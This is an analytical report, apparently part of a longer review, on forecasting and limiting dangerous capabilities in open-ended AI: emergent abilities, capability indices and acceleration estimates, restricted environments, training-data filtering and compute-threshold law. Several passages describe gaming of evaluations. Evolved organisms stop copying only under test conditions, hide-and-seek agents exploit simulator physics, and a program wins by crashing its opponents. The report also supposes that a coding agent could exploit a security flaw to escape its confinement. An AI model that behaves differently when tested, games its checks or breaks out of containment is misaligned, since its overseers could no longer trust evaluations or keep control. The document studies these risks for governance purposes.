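The supervisor can measure the rate of new artifacts by counting them. The fraction that is dangerous is much harder to measure because it is so small. Suppose the supervisor's staff examine all 24,000 artifacts from the first year and find nothing dangerous. As with the forked runs, dividing three by the number of trials gives the highest fraction that is still plausible, here one in 8,000. At that fraction, the chance of a dangerous artifact in the second year is 95 percent, so a clean first year is compatible with anything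 from almost no risk in the second to near certainty.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous artifacts turn up independently and at a constant rate, which is doubtful in a system that builds on its own products. A program that breaks into one kind of computer could be the stepping stone to several other dangerous programs. If dangerous artifacts always came in batches of five, the same average of 0.24 a year would mean only a 5 percent chance of getting any in a given year, but if any appeared, the supervisor would face five at once. The fraction of artifacts that are dangerous could also rise as the archive fills with more capable ones, which would make even an accurate figure for last year too low for this year.

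Clustering doesn't stop the total from being regular, as Tria, Loreto and colleagues showed in 2014 in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*. They studied long records of human activity, including the words in a collection of books, people's edits to Wikipedia, the tags they gave to web pages and the songs they played online. A novelty was the first appearance of a word, page, tag or song. The novelties came in clusters, yet their number $D$ grew smoothly with the length of the record $N$, roughly as

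$$D(N)\propto N^{\beta}$$

with $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, a record has to be four times as long to contain twice as many different items.

Tria and colleagues explained this with an urn of coloured balls, based on Kauffman's idea that each novelty makes others possible. Someone draws a ball at random, writes down its colour and puts it back with $\rho$ extra balls of that colour. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds $\nu+1$ balls, each in a different colour that is new to the urn. When $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours drawn after $N$ draws grows in the long run as $N^{\nu/\rho}$. For example, if the person adds two extra balls after every draw and two new colours after every novelty, $\rho$ is 2 and $\nu$ is 1, so the number of colours drawn grows as the square root of the number of draws.

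As with the TAP equation, anyone who knows the two settings can forecast the number of novelties, but not what they will be or which will be dangerous. Most of the novelties in the data were new only to a particular person or record, such as an existing song that a listener found for the first time. The regularity is therefore good evidence about how people explore what already exists, but weaker evidence about inventions that nobody has made before.

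### Smooth loss and sudden skills

The first overall measure of language models that researchers learned to forecast was the loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along smooth power laws as developers increase network size, training text and computing power.

Particular skills looked much less orderly. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that developers could forecast a model's loss but not what the model would be able to do. One of their examples was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) got fewer than 1 percent of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8 percent right and the 175-billion version got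 80 percent. They also noted that people can ask a language model for almost anything, so a skill may go unnoticed until someone tries it.

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases the same year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

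Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the suddenness usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model gets each part right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

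| Chance of getting one part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no partial credit, steady improvement on the parts of a task looks like a long period of failure followed by a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the leap became a gradual rise. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by scoring them more strictly.

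This explains many of the leaps but doesn't make them harmless. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails unless all of them work, the all-or-nothing score is what matters to the victim. The partial score is useful because it rises earlier, which gives a supervisor time to prepare. But to use it, the supervisor must already know which attack to worry about and what its steps are.

Later research has supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's loss falls below a certain value, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than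 it otherwise would. In some cases this let them predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reported that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of the cases they examined.

Researchers can sometimes forecast a skill they have already written a test for, but an open-ended system may produce skills that have no test.

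### From single tests to a capability index

A single test can't support a long forecast, because AI models soon get nearly everything on it right. Developers then switch to a harder test, whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

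A capability index combines many tests into one scale. Ho and colleagues described a method for this in December 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

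$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test, as long as enough models have tests in common. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they share no test, because other models link them through shared tests.

A hypothetical example shows how this turns irregular scores into a straight line. In it, capability rises by two units a year, and there are two tests, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1.

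| Year | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Someone who watches only the hard test sees almost no progress for two years and then a sudden rise, even though capability has grown at a constant rate. The index therefore removes some apparent surprises. Ho and colleagues used it to measure the speed of progress, forecast future capabilities and detect sudden accelerations.

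It does this by reducing each model to one number, which hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did consistently better on software and worse on mathematics than expected from their overall index values, though the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point in two recent models. Two models with the same index value can therefore differ in the skill a supervisor is worried about.

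### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes internal tests. Its models' scores rose along a nearly straight line until April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a safety and performance report), Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That put it about five months ahead of the trend.

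Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on which model it chose as the start of the new trend. When the trend started at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate. When it started one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times the old rate. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the 4.3 figure, which is based mostly on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

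When a single model scores above the trend line, progress may have jumped once and then continued at the old speed, or it may have become faster for good. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts, and only results from later models can show which is right. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only one point above the old line. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score gave little evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

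The cause was also unclear. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that AI models had not helped them significantly. In a passage quoted by Forecasting AI Futures, the company calls this its most direct evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". A larger training run could also have contributed. If so, the jump might not have recurred.

The jump didn't show up on every test either. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted on a Microsoft test of cybersecurity skills. A forecast of that score based on the index would have been too high. The opposite error is also possible, because a dangerous skill could improve sharply while the index stays on trend.

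### Is progress speeding up?

More evidence came in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index alone, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

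Lead time varies greatly across this range. A capability three years away at the old pace would be about 28 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice and 12 months at three times, even if progress didn't accelerate any further. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

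Unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but the unreleased models made that reading hard to maintain. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders therefore had less data than Anthropic's staff just when they needed to know whether the trend had changed. METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public August risk report and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

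METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so something else had to explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the change to AI's help with research, with a great deal of uncertainty. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. The answers were quick guesses, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR found that people still led the work and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without them.

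The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on others, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress even more. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team partly disagreed.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the details could help other companies go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. The published growth in the index is itself evidence of a speed-up, but the case that AI caused most of it depends much more on evidence the public can't see.

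The cause matters for forecasting because a company can spend more on one model without doing so again, whereas AI that speeds up research may help to build a successor that speeds it up further. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports on an interview, published on 30 November, with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind. He attributed faster development and better models there to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop later AI. Mint gives no measurement of the speed-up, so the interview is much weaker evidence than METR's assessment.

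The speed-up from AI can be uneven even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a forecast of the average would have been well off for both.

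### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including some of his own, and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI researchers did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons it would have worked quite well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

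Some of the errors were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. But AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most forecasters predicted lower scores than Todd on both tests.

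Other forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take people three hours, as measured by METR. AI reached that level in April, and Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by then.

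Todd gives two reasons for the early misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd had read test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On the S-shaped curve that capability indices use, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

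The second mistake is easy to avoid, but the first is hard to rule out in advance. A forecaster who trusts every short acceleration will overreact to one-off jumps, and one who waits for proof will be late whenever a trend has changed. A supervisor can allow for both possibilities by planning for a range of speeds. In the earlier example of a capability three years away, preparations that take 18 months may be finished in time if progress runs at twice the old pace, but would be six months late at three times the old pace.

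In mathematics, forecasting the trend correctly would still not have been enough. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

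Todd was wrong partly because he underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise, and partly because he thought that solving hard problems with known answers might be quite different from having new ideas. Even a perfect forecast of the scores would not have settled whether the two were different, or which open problems AI would solve first.

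## Does limiting an agent's tasks and environments limit what it can learn?

If supervisors can't forecast which dangerous skills an agent will learn, they might try to make some skills impossible to learn. Many open-ended agents practise in environments that another program generates. If none of those environments contains a computer network or a chemistry laboratory, an agent that learns only from them might never learn to attack networks or make poisons.

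For some kinds of knowledge, this follows from information theory. Let $W$ be a fact about the world, such as the code to a particular safe. Let $D$ be everything the agent experiences in training, and $\theta$ the trained agent. If the agent starts out knowing nothing about $W$ and has no other source, then

$$I(W;\theta)\le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training can't give the agent more information about the fact than its experience contained. If the code has eight digits and no environment depends on it, the agent's chance of guessing it is one in 100 million, however long it trains.

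Limiting an agent's tasks and environments can withhold only facts that the agent would have to observe or be told. An agent that knows how an encryption method works may find a flaw in it by reasoning alone. The limits also fail if the environments contain more information than their designers realise, or if the agent brings knowledge from earlier training.

### What designers can restrict

The simplest generators build each environment from a few numbers. POET describes an obstacle course by features such as gap width and stump height. A designer can limit the difficulty by limiting those numbers, and no setting can add an object the features don't describe, such as a keyboard.

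XLand2, the simulated 3D world in which AdA learned, has far more variety. As DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) explains in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, each task combines a physical layout with a game, which sets a goal and some rules. One rule, for example, might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. A game can hide its rules, so the player has to find them by experiment. These parts allow more than $10^{40}$ tasks, from which the team drew a training pool of 25 billion (50,000 layouts times 500,000 games). But every task is still about moving simple objects around, because the designers supplied nothing else.

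Other generators write environments as program code. In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model writes Python code for the simulated world, the rule for rewarding the agent and the condition that ends an attempt. Python can express any computation, so in principle the model could produce anything a computer can simulate. For the experiments, the researchers confined it to one physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions, including doing nothing. They hope later versions will install other simulators or write new ones.

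OMNI-EPIC's starting examples restricted it much less than its simulator did. None of its three initial tasks included moving objects, but it later created moving platforms, levers and buttons. A designer using this kind of generator can reliably withhold tools and network access, but restricting the subject matter is harder because someone has to work out what each new program does.

The newest generators are world models, neural networks that predict what an agent will see after each action. Google DeepMind announced its latest, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, users can type instructions to change the weather or add people and objects while the simulation runs, and a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. DeepMind suggests using it to create training environments for robots and agents. The Free Press Journal's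 *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* notes that two minutes is short for a long training run and that details can drift in longer simulations.

A designer can restrict the instructions a world model receives, the actions an agent may take and the length of a session, but nobody has a list of parts that would show everything the model might generate. The model may also contain information about real places. *Like 2021 with LLMs*, from heise online, reports that Google has extended Genie with real locations from Street View. An agent that trains in a simulated city could therefore learn the layout of a real one.

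### Signs that a limited world limits the agent

AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of XLand2's tasks and the size of AdA's neural network. They think the system would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended with ten times as much computing power.

AdA can't have run out of tasks, because its main single-agent run was long enough to try at most about 5 percent of the pool. The run lasted 100 billion steps, and each attempt took at least 75, which allows at most about 1.3 billion attempts. If tasks are similar enough, novelty can apparently fade long before an agent has seen them all.

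A separate experiment by the Adaptive Agents Team gives better evidence that the tasks themselves matter. The team trained networks of the same size on either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on tasks they had never seen, especially those they found hardest, and larger networks gained more from the extra tasks. The team also found that simple environments can limit how much an agent gains from a larger network.

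In one handmade test, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand2. Human players could solve it, but AdA couldn't. The proposal predicts this result, although a single task can't show that rarity was the cause.

POET has a similar ceiling. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every course its parameters can describe. But we can't infer much about danger from either ceiling, since an agent could learn something harmful well before its progress levels off.

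### Skills the designers did not foresee

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a small arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders scored a point for each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Nothing rewarded the agents for using the objects, but each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve:

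| Games played (approximate total) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. About 270 million games later, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and "surfing" to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and an agent that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too.

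The environment still restricted what the agents learned. Baker and colleagues described its strategies as "inherently bounded" and doubted that a seventh stage would appear. When they made the arena vary less from game to game, fewer stages emerged. But the environment's builders misjudged where the limit was, and a long period without new stages made their mistake harder to notice.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs. In one, programs competed at a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved to play very distant squares, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash trying to represent the board. In another, a researcher tested digital organisms in isolation to remove those that had evolved to copy themselves faster. The organisms evolved to stop copying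 under test conditions and to copy quickly everywhere else.

These anecdotes were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't show how often such things happen. They do show that an environment includes the computer it runs on and the tests its designers apply. The noughts-and-crosses program won by crashing other software, which was not designed to be part of the game. In an environment for coding agents, the equivalent of box surfing might be exploiting a real security flaw in the software meant to confine them.

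Skills can also transfer to tasks outside the training set. AdA improved with practice on more than 80 percent of its unseen test tasks, without further changes to its network. But those tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the ones it had trained on. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same physics. After some further training, the agents did slightly better than two comparison groups on three tasks, including one that required remembering a starting position. They had no such advantage in counting hidden objects or building a shelter, even though the hiders had built shelters throughout their training. These results suggest that skills transfer to some new tasks but not others, at least for agents trained from scratch.

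Many newer agents start from a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Such an agent has learned some chemistry from that text, even if its designer keeps chemistry out of its practice environments. Practice on harmless tasks may also make the agent better at planning, experimenting and correcting errors, and it could then apply those skills to chemistry. To limit the agent's knowledge, the designer has to restrict the text used to train the language model.

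### Removing a subject from the training text

In 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents.

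The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran another version that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss of general ability.

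The effects of filtering were also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant biology, and the models mostly failed to learn it. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as attempts to suppress the knowledge after a model had learned it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a model from learning medicine, but not the rest of biology, by removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. One reason to filter tokens is that a model can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

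They measured the effect by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing power the filtered model had used. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, with an ordinary model needing about one-thirtieth as much computing power as the filtered one. Both methods worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

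Developers can strengthen the effect of filtering out an unwanted subject by also training the model to get worse at it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, alternating such steps with normal training on filtered text. To predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text, their 1-billion-parameter model had to be trained on more than 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only had the filtering.

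These are the best results discussed so far for keeping a subject out of an AI system, but all three studies used small models and stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could use the answer when a passage containing it was included with the question. Adding circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tried worked when the model was both trained further and given a passage to read.

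An open-ended agent may look things up in the normal course of its work, and if its network keeps learning, it also trains on what it finds. If 1,000 copies of an agent each read 100 tokens a second (an invented figure), together they would read 300 million tokens in 50 minutes. They would still have to find enough good text on the subject, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the main obstacle for a human attacker too. Filtering therefore works best when the agent has no access to the filtered-out material or its network is frozen.

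O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If they are right, it will be hard to filter out the ability to attack software, since much of that ability comes from knowing how software works. A developer who removed all of that knowledge would no longer have a useful coding agent.

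### Avoiding unwanted discoveries during a run

A supervisor could let a search range widely but keep it away from particular results, rather than removing a whole subject. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this called selective discovery. It builds on an earlier system that evolves images and keeps the best one in each of many categories. Researchers would give the search lists of wanted and unwanted categories. It would succeed if it found good images for every wanted category without ever finding a good one for an unwanted category. In a simpler version, a novelty search would look for as many new ways to steer a robot as possible, without ever testing one that hits a wall.

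"Without ever" is a demanding condition, because the search has to reject a bad candidate before trying it. Suppose that 100 of the candidates in a run would be harmful and that a screening program misses 1 percent of harmful candidates. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

or 63 percent. To bring this down to 1 percent, the program could miss only about one harmful candidate in 10,000. A screen that strict would probably reject many harmless candidates as well.

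If Stanley and Lehman are right, some of the rejected candidates would have been stepping stones to wanted results. The loss may be tolerable when a search has several routes to a result, since Avida's hardest function could still evolve without rewards for one or two of the simpler ones. But the Avida experiments only withheld rewards, whereas selective discovery forbids whole categories. Ecoffet and colleagues described the benchmark but did not run it, so they have no measurement of how much a real ban would hinder discovery.

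Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. If $S$ is the set of known safe behaviours, the system may try a new behaviour $b$ only if

$$\min_{s\in S} d(b,s)\le\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two behaviours and $\varepsilon$ is the furthest step allowed. Researchers have used related methods in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for a fixed task. For open-ended systems, Sheth and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research, not as something they have tested.

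If $S$ never changes, the system will eventually run out of new behaviours near it. If every behaviour that passes a safety check joins $S$, exploration can continue, but the limit moves with it, so after 100 steps the system could be $100\,\varepsilon$ from where it started. In Picbreeder, an image of a car evolved from an alien face through small steps of this kind. The safety check then matters more than the distance limit, and it has to work on behaviour that is less and less like anything people have examined.

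The measure of distance can also mislead, because an agent that archives an email and one that deletes it may differ by a single command even though the effects are different. Novelty search struggled in the maze when Lehman and Stanley described robots only by their distance from the exit, and a safety limit based on a poor description of behavior would have the same weakness.

Sheth and colleagues also propose complexity budgets, which would limit how complex or how new each artifact can be compared with the one before, mainly to help human reviewers keep up. The budgets would slow discovery, and might rule out whole lines of it if some useful results require a large jump. They also wouldn't limit total complexity, because the limit applies only to each step. If every artifact may be 10 percent more complex than its parent, complexity can grow more than tenfold in 25 generations.

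A budget also needs a measure that an agent can't easily get around. Program length is easy to count, but an agent with a skill library can write one short line that calls ten long procedures. The count would have to include everything the program calls. Even then, length wouldn't reliably indicate whether a program is dangerous, so a budget is better suited to slowing a run down than to controlling what it produces.

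Sheth and colleagues argue that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty must make the third worse. Their main example is OpenClaw, whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This shows that a fast-growing collection can be insecure, but it doesn't show that every such collection must be. In the filtering experiments, removing one subject caused little measurable loss elsewhere, which suggests that some restrictions do little harm to other skills. Restrictions are likely to do the most harm when the unwanted skill shares its stepping stones with the wanted ones, as attacking software does with writing it.

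## Can compute thresholds govern an open-ended training run?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which a developer takes on legal or voluntary duties. Such thresholds seem to suit open-ended systems, because a regulator can count the operations in a run even if nobody knows what the system is learning or can list what it will produce.

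### Why regulators count operations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute became the usual trigger. Large training runs need so much electricity and equipment that outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. The number of operations can be measured and roughly indicates capability.

A developer can also estimate the figure before training starts. If a language model has $N$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, the training takes about

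$$C\approx 6ND$$

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work backwards and adjust the model. A developer who plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore knows in advance that the run will take about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

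For years, training compute also tracked capability well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Above that, a general-purpose model legally counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer has to assess and reduce the risks, test the model's safety and report serious incidents. The count is cumulative. Under Recital 111, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, it includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data if they are meant to improve the model before release.

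California's SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, summarises its main duties as being transparent, reporting incidents and not misleading anyone about catastrophic risks. Penalties go up to $1 million. The definition California passed in 2025 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" along with the original run, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. Under both laws, repeated rounds of training on the same model add up. SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence for future policy. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies can check what the companies say.

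New York's legislature also chose $10^{26}$ FLOP when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, along with a minimum computing cost of $100 million. That version also applied to models distilled from a covered model, meaning trained on its output, if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that bring it closer to SB 53, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal executive order required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

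A second paper by Ansari, *Beyond Training* (2026), compares the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs after training. An open-ended agent may do nearly all its work through inference.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts to improve its own code and processes 10 million tokens in each. The underlying language model uses 100 billion active parameters for every token. (Many models activate only some of their parameters at a time.) Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the whole run takes

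$$2\times10^{11}\times10^{4}\times10^{7}=2\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. The agent would need 5 million attempts to reach the EU threshold. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the 10,000 attempts would cost $100,000.

The calculation leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute when the model has more text in view. Attention adds about $2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,d\,n_{\text{ctx}}$ FLOP per token, where $d$ is the width of the attention output and $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in view. With 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens in view, this doubles the total to $4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which is still 250 times below the EU threshold.

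Even the smaller figure may not count. If the agent saves its improvements as code, prompts or entries in a skill library, the model's parameters stay the same, so it is hard to call the run training or a modification of the model. If the model was already on the market, the run also can't count as work done before its release. But if the developer then trains the next version of the model on the agent's output, the attempts look like synthetic data generation, which the EU counts, and training on all 100 billion tokens adds another $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Two runs that make the same discoveries can therefore have different legal totals, depending on whether the discoveries are kept as text or trained into a network.

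The law may still cover the system, because its base model may already be above the threshold. But in that case the run has no further legal effect. If the base model took $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the attempts and the extra training together raise its total by 0.16 percent. A model crosses the threshold only once, and an open-ended agent can acquire a dangerous skill at any time after that.

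The company that runs the agent may also not have trained the model. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, that threshold would be about 200 times the compute used for the attempts and the extra training combined.

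Other open-ended systems, such as SPADE, do keep training their network. The formula $6ND$ still works for them, but $D$ isn't fixed in advance. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. They can notify it before training starts if the run is planned, but if the run has no planned end, they may not know they will cross the threshold until they reach it. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because software can keep a running total and warn the operator well before the threshold.

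### How well compute still tracks capability

The case for a fixed threshold weakened on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR had similarly found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up.

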